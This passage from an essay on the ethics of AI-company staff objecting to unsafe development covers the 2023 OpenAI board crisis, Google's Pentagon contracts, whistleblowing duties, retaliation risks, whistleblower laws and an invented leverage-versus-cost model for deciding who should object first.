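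People can have a duty to act even when their own effect is small. Wood describes a case where the customers of a bar watched a rape and did nothing. Even if no customer could have stopped it alone, each could have tried to get the others to help, and Wood thinks each had a duty to do so. Likewise, an engineer who expects to fail alone should begin by asking colleagues what they think, which is also much less risky than refusing in public.

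People also can't excuse themselves just because what others did was enough to cause the harm. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a review essay, gives the example of two people who each light a fire big enough to burn down a house. The fires join and burn the house down. Neither person made a difference, given what the other did, but the law will hold both liable.

### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

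The clearest display of group leverage at an AI company was OpenAI employees' effort to reinstate their chief executive, Sam Altman, rather than a protest about safety. The board dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the dismissal as a board member.

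Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and only Adam D'Angelo stayed.

The board had all the formal authority but lost because it could not replace nine-tenths of the company's staff. Their threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they would have lost much less than usual by leaving. They also had a financial reason to sign the letter, because a planned sale of employee shares was in doubt. Investors were pressing the board at the same time, so the letter alone doesn't explain the result.

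Some signatures mattered much more than others. The remaining directors learned from Sutskever's signature that a fellow director had changed his mind. The seven-hundredth engineer to sign probably had no effect beyond making a colleague who hadn't signed feel more conspicuous.

### Google's military contracts from 2018 to 2026

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen employees resigned.

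In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A few days later it published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, though it did not rule out other military work. In October it decided not to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

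The signatories were less than 5% of the workforce, a far smaller share than at OpenAI. But AI researchers were scarce, and the publicity embarrassed the company. The contract was also reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, so Google lost little money by giving way, although executives had hoped for larger contracts later. The protest changed what Google did but not the Pentagon's plans, because other contractors continued working on Maven.

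In February 2025, less than seven years after making the promise, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Google didn't need any outsider's agreement, because the promise existed only in a company policy.

Earlier in 2026, staff of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, about the Pentagon's demands. In April about 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, wrote to Pichai again. They asked him to refuse all classified military work because they could neither see nor stop harmful uses on a secret network. Google announced a classified contract the same month. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a DeepMind engineer, Sofia Liguori, stopped work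 the day after the announcement by using up her sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October.

*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), which relays a BBC investigation, reports that the contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract also states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who left DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto what the Pentagon did with its AI. Google replied that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process and has safe channels for staff concerns.

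Several changes help explain why a method that worked in 2018 failed in 2026. Google's parent company had more than doubled in size, to about 190,000 employees, so the signatories made up only about 0.3% of the workforce. Google had also become easier to replace. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) lists it as one of eight companies in agreements on classified networks that the Department of War announced on 1 May. If Google had refused, seven others would have been left to do the work. The Pentagon had also become a far more important customer. Because these changes happened together, nobody can say which mattered most.

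The people who won in 2018 could not save their leverage for later. Some left, and the company hired many others who had never signed anything. While employees briefly have leverage, it is therefore worth using it to get something that management can't withdraw alone, such as a term in a contract with a third party, a veto for an outside body or a law. The safety engineer's colleagues, for example, might ask for a rule that the board must approve any shortening of tests, instead of a promise to finish the tests this time. The board could still change that rule, but it would have to do so openly and take responsibility.

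### Leverage is not guilt

Many people will find it unfair that a professor who did nothing wrong should have a duty to fix what a manager did wrong. The objection has some force, because the manager may escape attention if critics spend their time asking why professors are silent.

The best reply is that the two duties don't compete. According to the review essay on Young, one person's liability for a harm does not reduce anyone else's. A factory owner is responsible for keeping dangerous machines, and so are the buyers whose demands for lower costs discouraged her from replacing them. Wood adds that people who caused a harm owe more than those who contributed to it, who in turn owe more than those who could only help. So the manager can have a strict duty to restore the tests, while the professor has a weaker duty to ask publicly what happened to them.

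A person who ignores a duty based on leverage may later deserve blame. Young resisted this because she thought people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to accuse. According to Gunnemyr, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied that someone who puts off a forward-looking responsibility for too long can be at fault. The review essay also doubts that blame discourages people from helping. Campaigners against sweatshops won public support partly by blaming Nike, and many shoppers then felt they should do something too. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI researchers respond better to blame or to appeals that avoid it.

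### Giving up leverage to escape the duty

If duties follow leverage, people can try to avoid those duties by reducing their leverage. The research director could ask for a post without authority over releases. The engineer could stop reading the test results. Either could resign. Gunnemyr raises a similar question about whether shareholders can lose their responsibility by selling their shares, but he leaves it open.

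Arguably, the duty begins when a person has the leverage and a reason to use it. A swimmer who sees a child drowning and then ties his own hands fails the child as badly as one who walks away. Likewise, a director who hears about the missing tests and gets herself transferred the next day has already broken her duty. An engineer who stops reading the results because he suspects what is in them does no better.

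Ruggie's principles offer a useful rule for the harder case of resignation. A company that lacks leverage over a partner should first try to increase it, perhaps by working with others, and should consider ending the relationship only if that fails. It should also weigh the harm that leaving might do. An employee could follow the same order. Liguori used her resignation to object, by writing to her colleagues and speaking to the press, so it was not an escape by this test.

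This reply doesn't apply to people who avoid gaining leverage in the first place, such as a graduate who turns down a job at an AI company. Requiring her to take the job so that she could threaten to resign would be far too demanding, so the theory will not cover some people.

The opposite evasion may be more common. People can claim for years that they are saving their influence for a more important occasion. Turner lists this among the defences he expects from the senior people he criticises. Sometimes it is true, because people soon stop listening to someone who objects to everything. But someone who means it should be able to tell a trusted colleague in advance what event would make them speak. If that event comes and they stay silent, the claim becomes hard to believe.

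### Scarce skills and legitimate authority

The 4,000 employees who opposed Project Maven were unelected, but their rare skills let them make it harder for an elected government to carry out its decision to use AI in drone surveillance. Ruggie similarly feared that companies would take on the work of governments without democratic legitimacy. OpenAI's staff are an even more uncomfortable example, because they overruled a board whose formal duty was to the company's mission rather than its investors. They might have done the same if the board had dismissed Altman for ignoring a danger.

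Wood replies that requiring a connection limits the responsibility. A company has to use its influence in matters tied to its own business, and does not become a substitute government. Applied to staff, this requirement would allow Google's engineers to object to the use of models they built, but would not justify a strike over tax policy. It does not determine how far they may go in objecting.

A better reply is that the objectors left the decision with the government. Google's staff asked their own employer to turn down a contract, and some resigned. A democratic government has no right to any particular engineer's labour outside conscription, and it remained free to hire someone else, as it did both times. But sabotaging or secretly weakening the software would have taken the decision away from the government. Managers have a similar claim to run their company, but it does not include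 a right to expose hospital patients to a danger without hearing from the people who know about it.

The reply gets weaker as leverage grows. When the government can choose among eight suppliers, a refusal at one of them is a matter of conscience. If the staff of all eight refused together, or if a single researcher had an irreplaceable skill, the refusal would amount to a veto over public policy. So the people with the most leverage have the strongest duty to object and the most reason to be careful about what they demand. They can often ask for a better decision without dictating the result, for example by insisting on two more weeks of tests or a hearing before someone with the authority to decide. The safety engineer who holds up a release until the board has read his list of missing tests uses a great deal of leverage but leaves the decision to the board.

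## What objectors stand to lose, and when that excuses silence

A safety engineer who holds up a release until the board reads his list of missing tests may lose his job and the visa that depends on it. Whether it would be wrong for him to keep quiet depends partly on how much he can be morally required to sacrifice. Philosophers have worked on this problem mainly in writing about whistleblowing, where the sacrifices are often large.

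### When whistleblowing becomes a duty

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test in the early 1980s. He drew on the case of the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. On his view, an employee may take a concern to the public under three conditions:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
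2. The employee has reported the danger to their immediate superior and explained why it troubles them morally.
3. If the superior did nothing effective, the employee has exhausted the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

Going public becomes a duty under two further conditions:

4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer of the danger.
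5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to themselves.

The fourth condition, convincing evidence of danger, causes trouble in AI. The safety engineer can document that the company cancelled two weeks of tests, but not what those tests would have found. If only convincing evidence creates a duty to speak, a company can spare its staff that duty by not looking for the evidence. Meeting the third condition takes plenty of time, and an engineer with three days before a release can't work his way up to the board. The fifth condition is the most generous to the employee, because it means that someone with a lot to lose and little hope of success may speak but does not have to.

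Michael Davis, a philosopher who writes on engineering ethics, rejected this approach in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996). He thought it treated whistleblowers like passers-by who can prevent a harm while losing little, when whistleblowers usually lose a great deal and often prevent nothing. One of his examples was Boisjoly, whose testimony about Challenger damaged his career and came too late to save the crew. Yet it seems that he still ought to have told the commission the truth.

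Davis based the duty on complicity instead. It applies to people who learned what they know through their work for an organisation they joined voluntarily. They must reveal it if they believe that the organisation, though otherwise legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true. Davis did not require proof that would convince outsiders or any prospect of success.

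Suppose the AI company publishes a report implying that the model went through its full safety programme, and cites the one week of tests that the engineer ran. De George's test permits him to correct the report but probably doesn't require it. Davis's does require it, because the company is now using his honest work to mislead people. De George's test is the stricter one for an accountant at the company who happens to read an email about the missing tests. Davis's gives her no clear duty, even if she could save patients' lives by forwarding the email to a regulator, because her work has little to do with the deception.

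That is hard to accept, and so is the idea that the engineer may let his name support a false report whenever correcting it looks hopeless. It is better to accept both grounds. People whose work contributes to a wrong have a strict duty to stop contributing, and people who merely know about it have a weaker duty to help. The strict duty can require a person to give up more. A driver may not run over a pedestrian to keep his job, but few people think he must give up his job to stop a stranger from driving badly.

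### The cost ceiling

If the weaker duty has a limit, then above some level of personal loss a person is no longer obliged to object, though doing so may be admirable. Almost everyone accepts some limit of this kind. For example, a swimmer who sees a child drowning is not obliged to enter water that would probably kill him too.

How much an objector should be prepared to lose depends on what is at stake. An engineer can rightly keep quiet about a badly worded privacy notice to save his job, but he may have to risk that job over an attack on hospitals. Philosophers disagree about how much people must sacrifice to prevent harm. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. On that principle, an engineer who believes that AI could kill billions of people might have to give up his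 career for a tiny chance of preventing it. Wood's account of leverage requires only a modest sacrifice. Common opinion is closer to Wood's view, but a modest sacrifice seems too little to ask of someone who could probably prevent a disaster.

In practice, how someone objects often matters more than the exact limit on what they can be expected to lose. People who say they have too much to lose by objecting have usually considered only the riskiest way of doing it. Even if the engineer would lose too much by speaking to a journalist, that does not excuse him from asking his manager when the remaining tests will take place. If even that is too dangerous, he may be able to give his list to a colleague who is a citizen and has savings.

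Objectors can also be asked to bear greater losses for refusing to take part than for speaking out. The engineer may decide that he would lose too much by telling the public about the cancelled tests, but he would need a much better excuse for signing a statement that the tests took place.

### Whether high pay raises the ceiling

Some people expect firefighters to enter burning buildings that nobody else has to enter, because they chose the work and society pays them for it. Employees of AI companies also chose their work, and many earn a great deal. One could argue that their pay includes compensation for the risk of having to object.

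The argument that high salaries pay researchers in advance for objecting is weak for most of them. Companies pay them well because few people have their skills, and the salary would be the same if the work raised no moral problems. A company that punishes objectors can hardly claim to have paid them to object. The argument works better for people whose job includes saying no, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or the senior reviewers at OpenAI, because they accepted a role that serves its purpose only if they will sometimes displease the chief executive.

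Knowing the dangers is a better reason than high pay to expect an employee to accept losses for objecting. Leaders of several AI companies have said for years that the technology could be catastrophic, so somebody who joined one of them in 2025 can't claim that the dilemma surprised him. He could have prepared by keeping some savings or by deciding in advance what would make him leave. If he spent his whole salary on a house instead, and then feels he can't afford to speak, he is partly responsible for what he stands to lose. He should therefore be expected to bear greater losses before his silence is excused, if he could have foreseen and prepared for them. This argument has little force for a junior employee who had no better offer, or for one whose job became dangerous only after the company changed its policies.

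Demanding too much sacrifice could also do harm. If safety jobs came with an almost unlimited duty to make sacrifices, cautious people might leave those jobs to colleagues who worry less.

### What an AI employee can lose

**Dismissal.** Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid, so an objector who is fired has to show what the real reason was, which is difficult even for senior people. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies.

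In an earlier dispute that followed the same course, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a security incident. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the company then looked for a reason to dismiss him, settled on a leak of information that was not really secret, and told him he would have kept his job if not for the memo. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his departure. An outsider can't tell from either case how OpenAI treats objectors in general, but a colleague deciding whether to write a memo will notice that Aschenbrenner was dismissed after writing his.

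AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses any shares that haven't vested. Even vested shares in a private company can usually be sold only when the company arranges a sale.

The confidentiality terms in OpenAI's exit agreements put even vested shares at risk, and they were the reason Saunders did not leave quietly. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have barred former staff from criticising the company indefinitely, even based on facts already public. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign.

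When the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them. In July, lawyers for anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate whether the company had illegally restricted its staff, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley told OpenAI he was concerned that its agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators. In a letter, Senator Schatz's office asked the company to confirm that it would not enforce permanent bans on criticising it.

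The withdrawal helped OpenAI's former staff, but Bullock and Arnold point out that it did not change the law, so other AI companies could still propose similar terms. A court might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower. But the threat of a lawsuit can silence someone who would probably win, because they would have to pay a lawyer long before the court ruled.

**The right to stay in the country.** Many foreign engineers in the United States hold an H-1B visa, which ties them to an employer. Under a 2017 federal rule, those who lose their jobs have up to 60 days, or less if their permission to stay runs out sooner, to find an employer who will file a new petition, move to another immigration status or leave. Leaving and returning later can be much harder than staying. In September 2025 President Trump imposed, initially for a year, a $100,000 payment on many new H-1B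 petitions for workers abroad. Britain also normally gives sponsored workers 60 days.

A well-known researcher may find a new visa sponsor within a week. For a less prominent engineer whose last employer accuses him of breaking its rules, 60 days is very little time to find one. His partner may lose the right to work and his children may have to leave school, though they had no say in his decision.

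**Exclusion from the field.** Beri and Baker (2026) note in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that the AI industry is relatively tight-knit, which makes the social consequences of whistleblowing worse. Colleagues are often friends and flatmates. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a researcher they all distrust can't do that work anywhere. But the companies compete for talent. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of criticising OpenAI's safety culture, and Aschenbrenner went on to start an investment fund. Exclusion is a more serious threat to people whose skills are easier to find.

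### More money at stake but less need of it

A well-paid employee can have far more money at stake than a junior colleague and still be better able to bear the loss. Economists often assume that each doubling of someone's wealth adds about the same amount to their wellbeing. On this assumption, the harm from a loss depends on the fraction of their wealth that the person loses.

If a team leader with $8 million in savings and $4 million in unvested shares loses the shares, her wealth falls from $12 million to $8 million, a harm of ln(12/8), or about 0.41. If an engineer with $60,000 in savings and $180,000 in unvested shares loses his, his wealth falls from $240,000 to $60,000, a harm of ln(240/60), or about 1.39. The team leader loses about 22 times as much money, but the engineer suffers more than three times as much harm. If both risk only their shares, her expected harm is greater than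 his only if she is more than three times as likely to lose them.

The logarithm is only a convenient assumption, and the result depends on what people count as their wealth. Some employees with shares worth millions have never been able to sell any, and they pay rent from an ordinary salary. Large sums also affect people who don't need them. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone expecting that much may find it painful to give up, but this is a weaker excuse for silence than the fear of losing a home.

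An objector can also lose money because the objection works, rather than because the company retaliates. If the team leader persuades the board to delay a release, her shares may fall in value, since part of their earlier value came from the expectation that the company would hurry. She has no strong claim to keep a gain that depends on other people running a risk they never accepted, so this loss should count for much less as an excuse than a loss from retaliation.

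### How often objectors suffer

Beri and Baker tried to measure what happens to whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable cases and spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy, but none comes from the current race to build more capable AI.

Employers or others retaliated against between 17 and 20 of the 30 whistleblowers (57–67%). This is a range because the facts were unclear in some cases. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and at least four people received death threats. Speaking out damaged the careers of 43–57%, made little or no difference to 23–40% and helped 17–30%.

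These figures do not measure the safety engineer's chance of being punished. Beri and Baker warn that their sample contains only people who got their message out and favours famous cases. Employers may have more reason to attack someone in the newspapers, and an engineer whose manager quietly restores the missing tests will never appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Both effects would make the figures too high for ordinary objections. On the other hand, the lists would also miss somebody who lost his job before anyone listened. The study is good evidence that serious retaliation is common among prominent whistleblowers, but it is weak evidence about what happens to someone who asks an awkward question in a meeting.

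Half of the 30 reported first to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% had gone outside it by their last report. Many therefore did not follow De George's order, in which an employee tries every internal channel first. Some may have had good reasons, since a lack of trust that anyone would act was a deterrent in at least 40% of cases.

David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21, across five continents, for "It's about power" (2023). Most had never become whistleblowers. The researchers asked what ethical concerns they had and what they felt able to do about them. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their whole industry should exist, and included military work, surveillance and advertising. Respondents described raising questions, refusing tasks and leaving jobs. But even relatively powerful engineers often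 felt unable to resolve their concerns, because they were insecure about things such as money and immigration status, or because their organisation rewarded something else.

The respondents were not a random sample, and people may misjudge what they can refuse. An engineer who has never challenged his manager may overestimate the danger. But his belief still determines whether he speaks, so a company that wants to hear objections has to protect staff who object and convince them that they will be protected.

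### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. All three worked on safety, and two of them had helped investigate the intrusion at Hugging Face.

OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals "were about" safety concerns or speaking out, but ABC News reported that it gave no further details. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal. The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had reason to be nervous, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers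 for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages.

The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that board members and senior executives knew of this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and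 had asked the IT department to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking a story about less monitorable models to the news site The Information, and argued that the story had harmed their work. They had heard rumours about a board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had asked them about it.

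Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a rule on handling information while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for private conversations. Outsiders can't decide between the two accounts without the messages or the written policies.

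The dismissals raised the personal risk for other staff whether or not OpenAI was right. If it was, its employees still don't know which conversations broke the rules. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. It could do that without revealing anything about the three of them, and clear rules would help cautious employees more than a general assurance that they may speak freely.

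On 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman, asking him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also wanted answers by 13 November to 11 sets of questions, including whether other staff had lost their jobs after raising concerns. A letter of this kind can't compel a reply. The letter also drew attention to two OpenAI employees who had warned, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Constantin, executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The two employees had apparently tried the least risky form of dissent, an internal objection, without success.

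### Dismissals over contracts with Israel

Google and Microsoft dismissed staff for much more visible protests. In April 2024 Google employees occupied offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week. It said all of them had taken part in disruption, but the organisers said some had only been nearby. Some of those dismissed complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects employees who act together.

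Microsoft dismissed two employees in October 2024 after they organised an unauthorised vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In 2025 it dismissed several others who had interrupted company events, camped on its grounds or entered the office of its president, Brad Smith. That August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, and Smith credited the newspaper's reporting. The protests may have helped to make the company take that reporting seriously, but Google's staff protested too and Google kept its contract.

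Both companies cited the protesters' conduct rather than their beliefs, as OpenAI did two years later. That explanation is easier to check for a sit-in than for a Signal chat. People who occupy an executive's office also know that they will probably lose their jobs, so they can decide beforehand whether the cause is worth it. The OpenAI researchers thought they were doing their jobs, so they had no chance to make that decision.

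### What the law protects

No single law protects everyone who objects to unsafe AI development. Private employers in the United States can generally punish speech that no specific statute protects, because the constitutional right to free speech limits the government rather than companies. The main laws relevant to AI staff, and one proposed law, differ in whom they cover and what they let people report.

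| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Breaches of the law | Government, or managers and colleagues able to investigate |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues able to investigate |
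| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended to the AI Act from 2 August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI | The employer or an authority; the public in some cases |
| UK employment law | Employees and many other workers | Danger to anyone's health or safety, as well as crimes and breaches of legal duties | The employer or a regulator; others in limited cases |
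| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | AI employees | A substantial and specific danger, certain security weaknesses, or a breach of the law | Government, or people inside the company |

SB 53 covers the safety engineer but probably not the model trainer who notices strange traffic from an agent, since assessing safety is not her job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The law also requires the risk to involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali et al.). The engineer may not be able to show a risk that large without the missing tests.

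He may do better to report that the company broke its own safety promises. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company promised three weeks of tests in its framework, stopping after one week may break the law, and he can report the breach without proving that the model is dangerous. The trainer could try the same argument under California's general law. If a company promises little in its framework, its staff have less safety work they must do and fewer breaches they can report.

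The EU rules cover many more kinds of people and make the employer prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. But they only protect people who report breaches of EU law, and a dangerous decision may not break any law. It is also doubtful that they help an engineer in San Francisco whose only connection with Europe is that customers there will use the model. British law is unusual in protecting people who report a danger to health or safety even if no law was broken, which helps staff at Google DeepMind in London.

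The American bill would fill the largest gap in US law by protecting reports of serious dangers that are not yet illegal. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed the protections when OpenAI dismissed its researchers. At the start of October, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled after Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two safety bills.

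The bill would also make contracts that waive its protections unenforceable, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not stop a former employee from warning the government. But Bullock and Arnold point out that it would not cover disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups. They consider this limit sensible, because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee hand trade secrets to a competitor. With that limit, though, the bill would probably not have protected the OpenAI researchers' conversations with Greenblatt, even if Congress had passed it. Safety staff often need outside experts to help them work out whether something is dangerous before they are confident enough to approach the government.

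Legal protection can also come too late. A court may eventually restore a fired engineer's job and back pay, but a lawsuit can take years, and his visa may let him stay in the country for only 60 days after he loses the job.

### Who should pay for protection

An engineer who reports a danger bears the burden of doing so, while everyone else shares the benefit. It therefore seems fair that others should take on some of that burden. It would also be inconsistent to blame an engineer for staying silent while refusing to do anything to make it safer for him to speak.

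The company has the first obligation, because it creates the danger and controls most of the means of retaliation. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it. This should be the minimum everywhere, but it is not enough, because few people will trust a channel run by the employer they are accusing.

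Governments can provide a way to report concerns that does not depend on the employer. Beri and Baker propose an office for AI whistleblowers that would accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or a website, help people judge whether they have reasonable grounds for concern, and pay rewards. The SEC already gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty that results from their information, but in 2024 it received about 24,980 reports and made awards to only 47 people. A reward that comes out of a penalty also does not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

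Private legal funds are therefore worth having even where a good public office exists. Non-profits such as Whistleblower Aid and The Signals Network already help whistleblowers find lawyers. People who have grown rich from AI shares are obvious donors, and so are foundations that pay for safety research. They need no inside knowledge and run little risk by giving. The money should not come from the AI companies, at least not in a way that lets them choose which cases to support. Free early legal advice is more likely to prevent reckless disclosures than to encourage them, because a lawyer can tell a frightened employee which documents to leave alone and which official may lawfully receive a report.

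A fund of this kind would give employees who fear legal bills less excuse for silence, but it can't extend a visa. Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States reserves for people who help the authorities with serious investigations. An easier step would be to give visa holders who lose their jobs after making a protected report more time to find a new employer. Only the government could grant that extra time, and it might matter more to the safety engineer than any reward.

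## Combining leverage and risk in one rule

More time to find a new employer would make objecting less risky for the safety engineer, but it would not settle whether he should object before the research director or the professor does. The director has more leverage than the other two, and the professor has less to lose. A rule that counts both leverage and risk has to specify how much extra leverage outweighs a given amount of extra risk.

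### Four rules and an invented example

Let q be the chance that one person's objection changes the decision, B the harm that the change would avert, and c the expected cost to the objector. Multiplying q by B gives the expected benefit of objecting. B and c need a common unit that means the same for everyone, so c has to measure how badly a loss would hurt someone rather than how many dollars they would lose. The duty to object could then fall first on:

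- the person with the highest expected benefit, qB
- the person with the lowest cost, c
- the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, qB/c
- the people whose role covers the problem, while others have to act only if those people fail.

Suppose finishing the cancelled tests would prevent 1,000 units of harm. Besides the four people in the original example, a former employee who still owns shares in the company has heard about the tests. All the figures are invented.

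| Person | q | c | qB | qB/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research director | 5% | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Engineer on a visa | 1% | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Former employee with shares | 0.5% | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Professor | 0.2% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Each rule puts these people in a different order.

| Rule | Who should object first |
|---|---|
| Highest qB | Director, engineer, former employee, professor, voter |
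| Lowest c | Voter, professor, former employee, director, engineer |
| Highest qB/c | Director, professor, former employee, engineer, voter |
| Role-holders first | Engineer, director, then the others in no set order |

Ranking people by expected benefit alone, or by risk alone, gives implausible results. Ranking by expected benefit puts the engineer second, although he would suffer an expected 40 units of harm to prevent 10. Ranking by least expected harm to the objector puts the voter first, although the voter's letter has a one-in-a-million chance of changing anything.

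The role-based order ignores both q and c, but people can work it out in advance from their job descriptions, without guessing at anyone's savings or influence. The engineer comes first because his job is to report missing tests, and the director comes second because she can't refuse approval over a gap she doesn't know about. But the professor has to wait until both have failed, and by then the company may have released the model.

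The ratio comes closest to the proposal that people with the most leverage and the least risk should go first. It also helps show whether an objection is worth making. A ratio above 1 means the expected benefit exceeds the cost, as it does for the director, the professor and the former employee. Someone who thinks people may count their own losses double would ask for a ratio of at least 2 and require only the director and the professor to speak.

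One flaw is that a tiny personal risk can produce a high ratio. Suppose a student could sign an online petition at a personal risk of 0.00001, with a one-in-ten-million chance of changing the decision. His ratio would be 10, four times the director's, although his signature would achieve almost nothing. So people further down the list would also have to object, until there is a reasonable chance of success.

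A limit on the harm a person is expected to accept makes a bigger difference. A limit of 15 units excuses the director, who would lose 20, as well as the engineer, so the professor is the first to object. The professor, the former employee and the voter together have only about a 0.7% chance of changing the decision, compared with the director's 5%. The limit spares the director 20 units of harm but gives up an expected benefit of 50.

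That is a reason to set a higher ceiling when more is at stake, or for someone whose job includes refusing approval. It is also a reason for others to reduce what the director stands to lose. If a legal fund and the offer of another job reduced her loss from 20 to 15, she would no longer be excused from objecting, and five units of help would have produced an expected benefit of 50.

Nobody can measure a 0.2% chance of persuading a company, so it matters how easily the order changes. If the director's chance were 3%, her ratio would fall to 1.5 and the professor would go first. The engineer's place is more secure, because his personal risk would have to fall from 40 to below 8 before he overtook the former employee. But people can easily misjudge very small chances by a factor of ten, and an error of that size would move the voter above the engineer. The ratio is precise enough to sort people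 into rough groups, but not to rank a 2.5 above a 2.

Changing B multiplies every ratio by the same amount, so it affects who has to act but not how the five rank. If B were 100, none of them would prevent as much harm as they suffered. If it were 10,000, the engineer's ratio would be 2.5 and even the voter's would be 1.

The figures also depend on how someone objects. The engineer's figures might be for giving a newspaper interview. If he instead gave the director a list of the missing tests, his chance of success might be 0.5% and his cost 2, for a ratio of 2.5. That would equal the director's ratio, and her 5% chance of success depends on somebody having told her about the tests. Both q and c also change if people object together, which threshold models of protest describe.

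### Need, proximity, capability and last resort

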